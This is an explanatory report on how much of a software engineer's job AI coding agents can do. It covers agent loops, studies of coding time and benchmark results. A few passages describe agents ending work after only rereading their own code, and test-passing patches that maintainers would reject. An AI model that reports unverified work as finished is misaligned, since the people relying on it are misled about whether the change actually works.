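# How much of a software engineer's work AI coding agents can do

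## What software engineers do and what a coding agent is

Software engineers build computer programs and keep them working. Writing code is the part of the job that outsiders usually picture and the part that AI has changed most. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now edit a company's program, test the result and correct their mistakes on their own. A language model set up to work this way is called a coding agent. How much of the engineer's job an agent has taken over depends on what the job involves besides writing code, and following one small change through a company shows most of that other work.

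### One change, from complaint to repair

Suppose a company sells an online booking system to small hotels. (The company and all its numbers below are invented.) A hotel in Chicago writes to complain that a guest with a booking for 14 March got a confirmation email that said 13 March, and arrived a day early.

Support staff have to work out what caused the problem in that message. The hotel may have typed the wrong date, or many other hotels may have the same problem and not have noticed. Sorting incoming reports by cause, urgency and who should deal with them is called triage. In this case, the support staff find four similar complaints, all from American hotels, and pass them to the engineers who look after bookings.

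An engineer can't reproduce the fault at first because her test hotel is in London. When she tries a Chicago hotel, she sees it at once. The booking program stores each arrival date as midnight Greenwich time. A week earlier, the email team changed its program to show all times in the hotel's local time. Midnight in Greenwich is still the previous evening in Chicago, so the emails show arrival dates a day early. Each program works as its owners intended, and it takes the engineer three hours of reading to find that the fault comes from the combination.

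So the engineer has to talk to the other team. The email team could make an exception for arrival dates, or the booking team could store a plain date without a time. The second option is cleaner, but it would break the accounting reports, which read the same field. They agree to add a second field for the plain date and leave the old one unchanged until accounting has stopped using it. Someone also has to decide whether to write to all the guests who already have a wrong confirmation, which is not a coding question.

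The engineer writes the fix only at this point. It adds about forty lines to the codebase, which is all the code that makes up the company's product. Some of the lines are boilerplate, routine code that follows a known pattern, like the few lines needed to add a field to a database. Scaffolding is similar code on a larger scale, and provides the starting structure of a new project or component. The engineer also writes tests, short programs that run the new code on known cases and check whether the answer is right. One test books a room in Chicago and checks that the email shows the date as 14 March.

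She submits all this as a pull request, a proposed set of changes that stays out of the shared code until someone approves it. During code review, a colleague reads the changes and asks what will happen to bookings made before them, since those have no plain date. The engineer adds a few lines to fill in the missing dates, gets her colleague's approval, and merges the changes into the shared code.

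Customers still have the old version. Release means putting the new one on the machines that serve them, often for a small group first in case something goes wrong. Monitoring means watching error counts and alarms afterwards. If confirmation emails stopped at two in the morning, that would be an incident, and the engineer on call, whose turn it is to be available that week, would get up and restore the service. This time nothing breaks, and support writes back to Chicago.

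Writing the code and tests was only one of many steps. The next section covers how much of an ordinary week that step takes, and the two after it cover how well agents do it, first in tests and then in daily work. The colleague's question about old bookings is covered under reviewing and repairing generated code. Triage, monitoring and the two-in-the-morning alarm are covered under support and incidents, and the bargain between the teams under deciding what to build and coordinating. Later sections cover how far faster coding speeds up the whole job, and then the gains that researchers have measured in developers and companies.

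The problems engineers work on also vary widely in how well defined they are. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, describes how its own staff work in *When AI builds itself*, which sorts engineering tasks by how much the engineer has to work out. A newcomer gets a task that someone else has specified, such as fixing an export button that doesn't work. A more experienced engineer gets a goal, such as finding out why the network slows down under heavy load, and designs the approach. The most senior people decide which problems deserve attention. The Chicago complaint first looked like a newcomer's task but became a question about how two teams share data, as bug reports fairly often do.

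### How a coding agent works

To give the same fault to an agent, the engineer starts the agent in the folder that holds the code and types an instruction. It says that arrival dates come out a day early for American hotels, and asks the agent to add a plain-date field, use it in the confirmation email, leave the old field alone, and write a test. *Coding agent fundamentals*, a set of course slides from UT Austin, recommends this kind of request, in which the person describes the result a user should see, adds the constraints that the agent can't find in the code, and lets the agent find the files. But most of that instruction came from the triage, the three hours of reading and the talk with the email team. The engineer could also hand over the complaint much earlier and ask the agent to look for the cause, but the agent would still have to learn about the agreement over the accounting reports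 from a person or from some record of the conversation.

Besides the instruction, the agent gets the codebase and a set of tools. According to Anthropic's manual *How Claude Code works*, the company's coding agent can access the files in the project folder, the history of recent changes, and a file of standing instructions for the project. It can also run any command the user could type into a terminal, the text window programmers use to control a computer. Users can connect it to outside services too.

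The model only produces text. A second program, called the harness, carries out actions such as editing files and running tests. When the model outputs a request to run the tests, the harness checks whether the user's permissions allow it, runs them, and adds the results to the text that the model reads next. The permissions range from requiring the user's approval for every edit to allowing most actions and blocking only those that an automatic check marks as risky.

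*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, repeats as it works. The harness queries the model, which replies with either a tool request or a final message to the user. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the output to the record so far, and queries the model again with all of it. One instruction can lead to hundreds of tool requests.

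Anthropic's *Agent loop* gives an example of a short run in which the user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in a single file.

1. The agent runs the tests, and three fail.
2. It reads the file and the tests that go with it.
3. It edits the file and runs the tests again. All three pass.
4. It writes a closing message with no tool request in it, and the loop ends.

Larger jobs take dozens of steps, and each result shapes the next request. A model's context window limits how much text it can take in at once, and the record of a long job eventually fills it. The harness then replaces the older part of the record with a summary. Anthropic warns that the summary may omit specific instructions from early in the conversation, so a detail like "leave the old field alone" could be lost on a long enough job. Anthropic recommends keeping lasting rules in the standing file, which the harness includes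 with every request.

The agent returns a set of edited files and a message describing them. The loop normally ends when the model stops calling tools, so the model itself decides that the work is finished. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes the result as "something it believes works". How far to trust that belief depends heavily on what the agent ran to check it. If every hotel in the tests is in London, all the tests pass even though the code is still wrong for Chicago. Some agents have run nothing at all. The slides from UT Austin describe a case from LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, in which an agent wrote a solution, reread its own code, decided it looked fine and stopped.

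For that reason, the slides leave the person to decide, before any edits, whether the proposed change is the right one and, afterward, whether the finished change did what it should. Someone who liked the plan can easily skip the second decision. In full delegation, a person largely skips both checks, handing a task to an agent and using the result with little or no inspection.

### Assistants came first

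Earlier tools, called coding assistants, suggest code or answer questions while a person edits and runs the code. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, describe the first of them, from 2021, as "super-charged autocomplete". The programmer began a line and the tool suggested the rest of it or the next several lines. Chatbots came next. According to *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic staff used them between 2023 and 2025 to generate short pieces of code, which they copied into their text editors. Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview in February 2025, and OpenAI released its Codex command-line tool in April.

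With an autocomplete tool, the engineer in the Chicago case would have had to find the right file, open it and start typing before she got any help. With a chatbot, she would have had to paste in the code and the error, copy the answer back into her code, run the tests, and return with the next error. An agent searches for the file, runs the tests and responds to new errors itself, so she can do something else in the meantime.

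Product names don't show this change. GitHub Copilot started in 2021 as an autocomplete tool. By November 2026 it was offering OpenAI's latest models for agentic coding and code review, according to GitHub's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol now available* (2026). Experiments with "Copilot" from 2022 and 2026 may therefore concern quite different tools, so readers need the date as well as the name to know what was tested.

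In late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The leading models for this work are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which also top the general capability index of the research group Epoch AI, as Hong notes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). Anthropic says in *Claude Fable 5.2* that the model can run loosely defined engineering work for days while coordinating hundreds of subordinate agents. The standard measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. Naam (2026) disputes its use as a guide to ordinary work, arguing in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google point to much shorter tasks.

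### Three quantities that get confused

Claims about AI and programming often confuse three fractions: the share of code that AI writes, the share of working time spent on code, and the share of the job that AI can do unaided. These fractions all differ for the Chicago change. Suppose that, without AI, the change took ten hours of staff time: one on triage, three on finding the cause, two on talking to the other teams, two on writing code and tests, one on review, and one on release and monitoring.

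If an agent had written all forty lines, the share of code written by AI would be 100%. This figure is the easiest to collect, since a company can count the lines it merges, and companies like to publish it. Anthropic put its own at more than 80% in May 2026. The figure doesn't measure hours of work, because a line of boilerplate counts the same as the one line that took all morning.

The coding share is the fraction of working time spent writing code, here two hours in ten, or 20%. If the three hours the engineer spent reading code to find the cause also count as coding, the share is 50%. So the number means little without its definition. The date of measurement also matters, because people spend less time typing code once agents do it. A low coding share in 2026 may therefore partly be an effect of AI rather than a limit on how much time AI could save.

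The opening question is about the share of the job that AI can do unaided, which is the hardest of the three shares to estimate. In the Chicago case, it could be less than 20%, because a person wrote the instruction and a colleague had to read the result. It could be more if the agent had traced the fault across both programs by itself. The share depends on what the company will accept without checking, which will differ between a confirmation email and a payment.

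A speedup is the time a task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI, so an agent that cuts two hours of coding to one gives a speedup of two on that task. Uplift is the gain in a person's whole output, which is smaller here because the other eight hours of work don't get faster. People also change what they work on when AI makes some tasks faster, which is called task substitution. The booking company might now fix thirty cosmetic faults that nobody would have touched before. It would then have more AI-written code, but its talks with the email team would take just as long.

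## How much of the working week goes on writing code

Published estimates of how much of the week developers spend coding range from about 11% to well over half, and much of that spread comes from differences in what researchers counted as coding. In most studies, writing new code takes roughly a tenth to a third of a developer's time. Including debugging and testing raises the range to between a quarter and about 60%. Nearly all of these figures predate coding agents, and many come from companies that sell products to developers.

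### Four ways to count the hours

The easiest method is a recall survey, which asks people to estimate how many hours, or what percentage of their time, they spent on each activity in a list. Few people track their hours, so most have to reconstruct the week from memory. They can easily report an afternoon set aside for coding as four hours of coding, even if it included two phone calls and forty minutes of reading. People who answer the survey may also spend their weeks differently from those who don't.

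A diary relies less on memory. For *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues asked developers at the software company SAP to note the start and end of every task for three working days. They collected 445 entries, about seven per person per day, so a ten-minute interruption was probably recorded as part of the surrounding task. Being studied can also change people's habits, and participants came out of this study more deliberate about when they used AI.

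Editor telemetry measures coding time without relying on people to record it. A plugin logs developers' activity in the editor, the program where they write code. The largest published example is Software.com's *Global Code Time Report*, which covers more than 250,000 developers from July to October 2021. The median developer spent 52 minutes per workday actively writing or editing code. Software.com estimates that another 41 minutes went on other work in the editor, such as reading code and reviewing pull requests.

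Telemetry doesn't rely on developers' memory, but it can't distinguish thinking from taking a break. If a developer works out a problem on paper for an hour and then changes one line, it records only the change. The plugin also covers only people who chose to install it, who may include hobbyists and people who do much of their work in another program. Software.com contrasts its own data, in which only about 10% of developers code for more than two hours a day, with a 2019 ActiveState survey in which over 75% said they did. It concludes that developers code less than they think. Some surely do, but the two datasets cover different people, and Software.com's average includes weekends. Developers asked about "coding" may also reasonably include the hour on paper.

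The most expensive method is observation, in which researchers follow or record people at work and classify what they see. *Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) reviews several such studies. In one, Xia and colleagues tracked 78 professionals for a total of 3,148 working hours, or about a week each, and found that they spent roughly 58% of the time understanding existing programs. In another, Minelli and colleagues looked only at sessions inside the editor and found that editing code made up about 5% of the activity.

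That 5% is far below the figure from Software.com, whose developers spent 52 of their 93 minutes in the editor on editing, or 56%. A likely reason is that pauses were treated differently. If someone types a word, thinks for thirty seconds and types another, one researcher may log half a minute of editing and another may log two seconds. Even when researchers observe developers, they still have to define editing and guess what a person staring at a screen is doing.

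### What Microsoft's developers reported

*Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel and colleagues, 2025) is the best recent, detailed recall survey. It studied developers at Microsoft, where most of the researchers worked. They first interviewed 12 developers to draw up a list of 16 activities. In June and July 2024 they invited 6,000 randomly selected developers in India and the United States, none of them managers, to fill in a questionnaire. Only 484 finished it, a response rate of 8%.

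Each respondent entered the hours spent on every activity over the last five workdays, and then the percentage each activity would get in an ideal week. The researchers turned the hours into shares by dividing them by that person's total. They reported these for the largest activities:

- communication and meetings, about 12%
- coding, about 11%
- debugging, about 9%
- architecture and design of new systems, about 6%
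- code review, about 5%

"Coding" here covers only writing code for new features. The list had separate items for refactoring (tidying up code without changing what it does), debugging, writing tests and setting up the tools needed to program. Someone who spent Monday fixing a bug and Tuesday writing tests for the fix could accurately enter zero hours of coding for both days.

Developers would like to code nearly twice as much as they do, but even their ideal week would be only about 20% coding and 15% design. The gap between actual and ideal time averaged 5.3 percentage points per activity for developers who had felt very productive, and 7.5 for those who had felt very unproductive. This is only a correlation, and a week full of urgent support tickets could easily cause both the larger gap and the feeling of being unproductive.

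Kumar and colleagues also asked developers what they would like automated, and 242 wrote an answer. Documentation came up most often (82 times), followed by setting up development environments (66) and writing or maintaining tests (60). Debugging got 15 mentions and refactoring 13. The categories did not include writing new features.

The survey covers one very large company, and only a small minority of those invited responded. It also coincided with a company-wide security push. Kumar and colleagues spread the invitations over a month to reduce the effect of the push, but they acknowledge that it may have distorted the typical week. One respondent complained that S360, which Kumar and colleagues class as security work in their list of automation requests, "takes up the majority of my time".

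### Why the same survey also gives 14%

*The AI-Native Developer* (Choudhuri, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, May 2026), published in the magazine *ACM Queue*, gives a higher figure for the time developers today spend writing code, roughly 14% of their week. It puts meetings at 13%, security and compliance at 11%, debugging at 11%, system design at 9%, customer support at 7% and code review at 6%.

The 14% figure appeared two years after *Time Warp* but almost certainly comes from the same measurement, so it probably does not independently confirm the earlier result. Brian Houck and Thomas Zimmermann worked on both publications. The later one names a survey of 484 developers as one of its sources, and the chart accompanying the 14% has nearly the same caption as a chart of averages in *Time Warp*.

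The 11% is most plausibly the median and the 14% the mean. The 11% comes from a box plot, which normally marks the median, the value for the person in the middle. The other shares in the paper also suggest medians. Means for all sixteen activities would have to add up to 100%, though medians would not. The five shares that Kumar and colleagues list add up to 43%. Even if each of the other eleven matched code review's 5%, the total would be only 98%, and four of those eleven took the least time of all.

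The mean and median differ because some people code much more than others. If five developers code for 1, 3, 4, 8 and 12 hours in a week, the median is 4 hours and the mean is 5.6. Security work at Microsoft must have been spread even more unevenly, since its mean was about 11% but its median was too low for the list of largest activities. Probably most developers spent a few hours on the security push and some spent most of their week on it.

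The mean is the better figure for a company that wants to know how many of its paid hours go on coding. In a 40-hour week, 14% is about five and a half hours. "Today" in the *ACM Queue* article refers to the summer of 2024, when AI at work was mostly autocomplete and chatbots.

### What the other figures count

Brandebusemeyer and colleagues found a share about twice Microsoft's. They asked the SAP developers to estimate their hours in a regular week, and 21 gave usable answers. On average, they estimated that writing code took 29% of their time, meetings 17%, debugging 14% and running tests 10%. They made these estimates from memory, before the study's diary began. The participants were volunteers from two SAP sites in California who all used Java, and one of the researchers works for SAP. With only 21 people, a few heavy coders can move the average by several points.

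Developers surveyed by Sonar, which makes tools for checking code, reported spending 32% of their time "writing new code or improving existing code". They divided their time among six categories, including maintenance (19%), testing (12%) and security issues (4%). *How much time do developers spend actually writing code?*, which presents the results, does not give the year of the survey or the number of respondents. Sonar uses the results to argue that companies should hand the upkeep of open-source components (free code written by outsiders) to a managed service.

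IDC, a market research firm, put coding at 16% of developers' working time in 2024, up from 15% the year before. *Developers spend only 16% of their working time on coding* (Danshyna, 2025) reproduces the full list of answers: application development (16%), requirements and tests (14%), security (13%), three operational categories (12% each), infrastructure monitoring (11%) and user experience (10%). These add up to 100%, but no category covers meetings, email, debugging or code review. Respondents therefore had to leave out time spent in meetings or count it under another category. If everyone left it out, and meetings took 13% of the week, as they did on average at Microsoft, coding's share would be about 14% of all working time.

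IDC's answers are also suspiciously close to an even split, which would give each of the eight categories 12.5%. Every answer is within four points of that. People who can't remember how they spent a month may divide the time roughly evenly among the options. The number of categories probably affects the other surveys too. An even split would give 17% to each of Sonar's six categories and 6% to each of Microsoft's sixteen, and coding got roughly double the even share in both. Part of the difference between Sonar's 32% and Microsoft's 14% may therefore come from how many categories each survey offered.

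Two other widely circulated numbers deserve less weight. Amazon Web Services announced in December 2024 that developers report spending "just one hour per day" on actual coding (Lake, 2024, *Amazon says developers spend ‘just one hour per day’ on actual coding*). Danshyna points out that Amazon offered no evidence and made the claim while advertising its own AI agent. Bakal cites a 2025 Atlassian report as independent support for IDC's 16%, but Atlassian's figure is identical and appeared a few months later, so Atlassian could be repeating IDC's number.

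Amazon, Sonar and Software.com all sell products that promise to save developers time, so it is in their commercial interest to report that coding takes up little of the week. But typing is also a small part of the job in the observational studies that Bakal reviews, which is some reason to believe that the share is small.

### Three definitions of the coding share

Bakal attributes most of the disagreement among these studies to how they measure work, and the same answers do give very different totals depending on what counts as coding. In the table below, the narrow definition covers writing new code, the middle one adds debugging and tests, and the broad one adds design and code review. The table uses averages for Microsoft because medians can't be added together, and it shows Software.com's minutes as shares of an eight-hour day.

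| Source | Narrow: writing new code | Middle: plus debugging and tests | Broad: plus design and review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft survey, in Choudhuri and colleagues | 14% | 25%, plus an unreported share for tests | 40%, plus an unreported share for tests |
| SAP developers, in Brandebusemeyer and colleagues | 29% | 53% | above 53%, no exact figure |
| Sonar | 32% | 44% with testing, 63% with maintenance as well | no categories for design or review |
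| IDC, in Danshyna | 16% | 30%, including requirements | no categories for design or review |
| Software.com | 11% | no separate figure | 19%, inside the editor only |

At Microsoft and SAP, the middle definition gives nearly twice the share that the narrow one does, for the same people and with the same method. At Microsoft, the broad definition gives almost three times the narrow share. The figures in the narrow column vary by about the same factor, from 11% to 32%.

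Definitions also account for some of the spread within the narrow column. "Writing code" at SAP could include refactoring, and Sonar's category explicitly includes improvements to existing code, while Microsoft's covers only new features. The rest of the spread comes from who took part, what else was going on at the company and whether the figure is a mean or a median. Nobody has given the same people all these questionnaires, so we can't tell exactly how much each factor contributes.

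Reading code is the hardest activity to classify. Most questionnaires have no category for it, so respondents have to record it under other activities, and this affects more than half of the working day if Xia and colleagues are right about how long understanding existing code takes. One person will count an hour of reading as coding because she was about to change something, while another will count it as debugging or review. In the invented Chicago repair, finding the fault took three hours of reading, which was longer than the writing took.

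Under the broadest definitions, coding takes up most of the job. According to Bakal, a 2025 survey of 24,534 developers by the toolmaker JetBrains found that 46% spent more than 60% of their working time on coding, including debugging and refactoring. Bakal nonetheless calls the literature "unanimous" that active coding takes a minority of the week. That claim is true under the narrow definition of coding but doubtful under the middle one.

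The middle definition seems the most useful of the three for judging coding agents. An agent runs tests and responds to errors as it works, so it might take over much more than typing. But people who argue that faster coding can't speed up the whole job by much usually quote the narrow share, which makes their case look stronger than it is.

### Seniority and company size

The time people spend on code varies with their job title. Software developers in Sonar's sample spent 39% of their time writing and improving code, against 32% for all respondents, who included managers and operations staff. Meetings and operational tasks took 14% of the developers' time, against 23% for all respondents. Managers spent twice as much time in meetings as the developers they supervised. DevOps engineers (who look after the systems that build, release and run software) and their managers spent 34% of their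 time in meetings.

Years of experience may matter less. In October 2025 Stack Overflow, the question-and-answer site for programmers, asked more than 800 developers to rate how much time their tasks took on a scale from 0 to 100 (*Tell us what you really, really… do not want to spend time*, 2025). Developers with more than ten years of experience and those with less reported spending similar amounts of time on daily coding, but the less experienced found it more frustrating. Those with five to ten years reported spending more time than the others on daily documentation.

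These are ratings, not hours, so the average of 67 for work on a company's own private code doesn't mean 67% of the week. Experience is also different from rank, since someone can write code for twenty years without ever leading a team. Kumar and colleagues note that team leads often have quite different workloads from the people they surveyed. The senior staff at Anthropic who decide which problems deserve attention do so because of their role, and a breakdown by years of experience would group them with veteran programmers.

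There is even less evidence on company size. Sonar reports that maintenance rises to 32% in organizations with more than 500 developers. Its summary presents this as a share of all working time, compared with 19% overall. But in the body of the article, the 32% directly follows the 25% of maintenance time spent on open-source components, so it may be the equivalent of that figure for large organizations. Larger companies plausibly have more old code to maintain and more teams to consult, but this number is a weak basis for estimating how much more.

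### How agents have changed the week

There are few figures for people who use agents every day. Most of the studies above collected their data before Anthropic and OpenAI released their command-line agents in early 2025, and even a study published in 2026 may use data from before then.

*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) comes closest to tracking a change over time. In October 2024 and again in April 2025, it surveyed professional engineers who used AI tools. Of the 158 people in the first round, 95 completed the second. Participants rated whether AI made them spend more or less time on six tasks. In the second round, 82% reported spending less time writing code and 2% reported spending more. Participants also reported less time on refactoring and testing, and almost no change in time on design and debugging. Code review was the only task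 with an average rating above "about the same", and it was only slightly above.

No single task changed by a statistically significant amount between the two rounds, but the balance between making things (designing, writing, refactoring) and checking them (reviewing, testing, debugging) shifted significantly towards checking. Vella and Blincoe suggest that part of the saved time goes into directing the AI, evaluating its output and correcting it, which they call supervisory engineering work. They inferred this from the ratings and written comments, because their questionnaire had no item for giving instructions to an AI.

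Their participants gave ratings rather than hours, so "much less time" could mean an hour a week or ten. Over 40% lived in New Zealand. The most popular tools in both rounds were GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT, so the results mostly describe assistants rather than agents. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, saw a similar shift in screen recordings of developers at work in early 2025. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), developers allowed to use AI spent a smaller share of their time coding and searching, and a larger share prompting, waiting and reviewing.

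The one relevant survey for late 2026 is *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026), which collected answers from 242 people in August and September. By its criteria, 71% were agent users, and more than half of all respondents used agents at least about once a day. One background question asked what share of work time went on "directly code-related tasks". Of the 228 who answered it, 132 (58%) said more than half, and 60 (26%) said more than three-quarters. Only 12 said a tenth or less.

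Ververs and colleagues recruited respondents through LinkedIn groups and their own contacts. Of those who named a country, 63% worked in Germany, and some respondents were students or researchers. Ververs and colleagues warn that the sample does not represent any particular population. Their article also combines all respondents' answers to the time question, so comparing agent users with the rest would require a new analysis of the raw data, which they have published.

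Even so, nothing in the answers suggests that code-related work has collapsed. In 2025, JetBrains found 46% of its respondents above 60%, which falls between the 58% above one-half and the 26% above three-quarters in this sample. The two surveys used different wording and different people, so comparing them could miss a moderate change in either direction. The question also didn't define "code-related", so time spent instructing an agent and reading its changes probably counted. These respondents could therefore have almost stopped typing code without their answers changing.

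SiliconANGLE's *AI-native software development requires a new engineering model* (2026) reports that about 65% of organizations say their engineering teams spend no more than 20% of their time on "net-new innovation". This figure classifies work by its purpose, not by whether it involves writing code, so the Chicago repair would not count as innovation even though it involved forty new lines of code.

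The engineers interviewed for Atlassian's *How AI is changing developer workflows* leave most of the implementation to agents, and write prompts and review the output themselves. Atlassian does not report how many hours they spend on any of this work.

Agents also make the old methods of measurement less reliable. In the survey by Ververs and colleagues, 59% used an agent that runs in a terminal. A plugin that logs typing in the editor would miss most of that work. Diaries can fail to separate the developer's work from the agent's. Ververs and colleagues quote the developer Peter Steinberger, who wrote in 2025, "I spend about 20% of my time on refactoring," and added that agents do all of it. Another developer they studied, Mitchell Hashimoto, had an agent repair a broken build while he was in a meeting. A diary with one line per hour would record only the meeting. Microsoft's list of sixteen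 activities also has no entry for supervising an agent.

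## What agents can finish in coding tests

The best coding agents now pass nearly every task in SWE-bench, which was for years the standard test of coding ability. They also finish about half of the well-specified programming tasks that would take a skilled person a working week. Software grades most of these tests, but when people have reviewed agents' work themselves, they have accepted much less of it.

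### A real bug and hidden tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking the answers. SWE-bench is a benchmark built from bugs that people reported and fixed in open-source projects. The agent gets the bug report and the codebase as it was before the fix, and has to write a patch, which is a set of edits to the files.

According to Epoch AI, the benchmark then runs two sets of tests on the patched code. The "Fail-to-Pass" tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The "Pass-to-Pass" tests passed before the patch and should still pass, which catches patches that fix one thing and break another. For the invented booking company, the first set would include the test that books a room in Chicago and expects 14 March in the email. The second would include the tests of the accounting reports. The agent doesn't see the tests that decide its score, and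 nobody reads the patch.

Models' scores on SWE-bench rose from low single digits to nearly 100% in two years, according to Anthropic. Companies mostly quote scores for SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 tasks that people screened for unfair tests. The tasks come from 12 projects.

### Would the maintainers merge it?

For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, covering 95 of the 500 tasks. The pull requests came from five models, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. Of the 296, 265 had passed the automatic tests. METR included the other 31, which had failed, to see whether the tests were rejecting good work, and found that they had done so on only one of the 27 tasks involved.

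Maintainers disagree with each other and with their own past decisions, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human patches, without saying who had written which patch. The projects had merged all 47, but the maintainers would now have merged 68%. METR therefore counted 68% as a perfect score, so a model with a merge rate of 34% would score 50%.

On that scale, the agents' merge rate was on average 24 percentage points below their score on the automatic tests. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some did not fix the reported bug.

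METR also asked how close each patch was to being mergeable, and about 85% of the human patches were at least four-fifths of the way there. By that easier standard, the agents still scored only about half as high as they did on the tests, so fussiness over style doesn't explain the gap.

The comparison put the agents at a disadvantage because they had a single attempt, while the human patches had already been reviewed and corrected. METR thinks better instructions could remove many of the faults, and does not interpret the result as a limit on what agents can do. But the maintainers did not require the agents to write tests, and the tasks were small, with the average human fix changing about 17 lines.

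Current agents may well do better than those of 2025. METR found that merge rates were rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but calls this evidence weak. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when the analysis includes only models that were the best available at release.

### Harder tests, and trouble with the marking

Epoch AI estimated that only 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were flawed. OpenAI later judged the benchmark more harshly and stopped relying on it, partly because the answers had appeared in models' training data. This contamination is hard to avoid when the projects and their fixes are public. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, which has longer and more realistic tasks.

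The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks also rose quickly, from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 80.3%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%, according to Leodex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5*.

OpenAI then audited the benchmark. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the whole benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. Some tests required details that the task description never mentioned, so correct solutions failed, and others checked so little that unfinished solutions passed.

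If about 70% of the tasks are sound, a score of 80.3% must include passes on broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Some of those passes may be good solutions, but we can't tell from the score. OpenAI had a commercial reason to doubt a ranking that its rival led, but it had already given up SWE-bench Verified for similar reasons.

The best scores are further from 100% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents on long jobs done through a terminal. MindStudio, which sells tools for building agents, reports 57.9% for GPT-6 Astra, 55.8% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 37.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Newer versions of the top two models have come out since.

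A few tests have no maximum score. In one, Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The task suits an agent unusually well because it can rewrite, run and time the code any number of times, and the results always show whether the last change helped.

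### How METR turns scores into hours

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates the length of tasks that AI agents can complete at success rates of 50% and 80%, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. This time horizon shows how big the tasks are, which a benchmark percentage doesn't.

METR first pays people with relevant skills to do the tasks and times them. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, it then runs each model about eight times on every task. METR fits the results to a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that gives the chance of success for each task length. The curve uses the logarithm of human time, so going from one hour to two counts as much as going from four to eight.

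Suppose an invented model attempts five tasks, each about four times as long as the one before.

| Time a person needs | Runs passed, out of 8 | Success rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 8 | 96% |
| 15 minutes | 6 | 83% |
| 1 hour | 4 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 2 | 17% |
| 16 hours | 0 | 4% |

The curve crosses 50% at one hour, so this model has a time horizon of one hour. It crosses 80% at about 18 minutes. The hour measures the size of the task, not how long the model worked, which might have been five minutes.

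METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Anthropic now puts the doubling time at about four months. The table below shows some of this growth.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | March 2024 | about 4 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | early 2025 | about 1.5 hours |
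| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | reported November 2026 | about a working week |

The later estimates are much rougher than the early ones. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours because the model passed most of METR's tasks. METR had few very long tasks and often had to guess how long they would take a person. It had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Mythos Preview then reached the upper end of what the test could measure.

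METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November 2026 and added much longer tasks. The estimate of a working week for GPT-6 Astra comes from a report by The Information. Faisal (2026) repeats it in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, along with a doubling time of 3.6 months. The working-week estimate is second-hand, but it fits the trend, since doubling every four months from 12 hours in February gives 48 hours by October.

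### Half the time is not reliably

An engineer who gives a 12-hour task to a model with a 12-hour horizon should expect the model to fail about half the time. Delegating the task can still be worthwhile if failures are obvious and have minor consequences, since she can discard the work and try again, but not if she needs another day to discover that the result is wrong.

Retrying a failed task doesn't always help. An agent with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may have an even chance on each one, or it may always succeed on half of them and always fail on the rest. A second attempt would be useless in the latter case, but the agent's time horizon is the same in both.

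The length of task an agent can finish drops steeply as the required success rate rises. METR figures quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for a 50% success rate but only 25 minutes for 80%. A logistic curve through those two points would reach 99% at tasks of about half a minute. That is too far from the data to be reliable, but it suggests that the 50% horizon is a poor guide to what an agent can do dependably.

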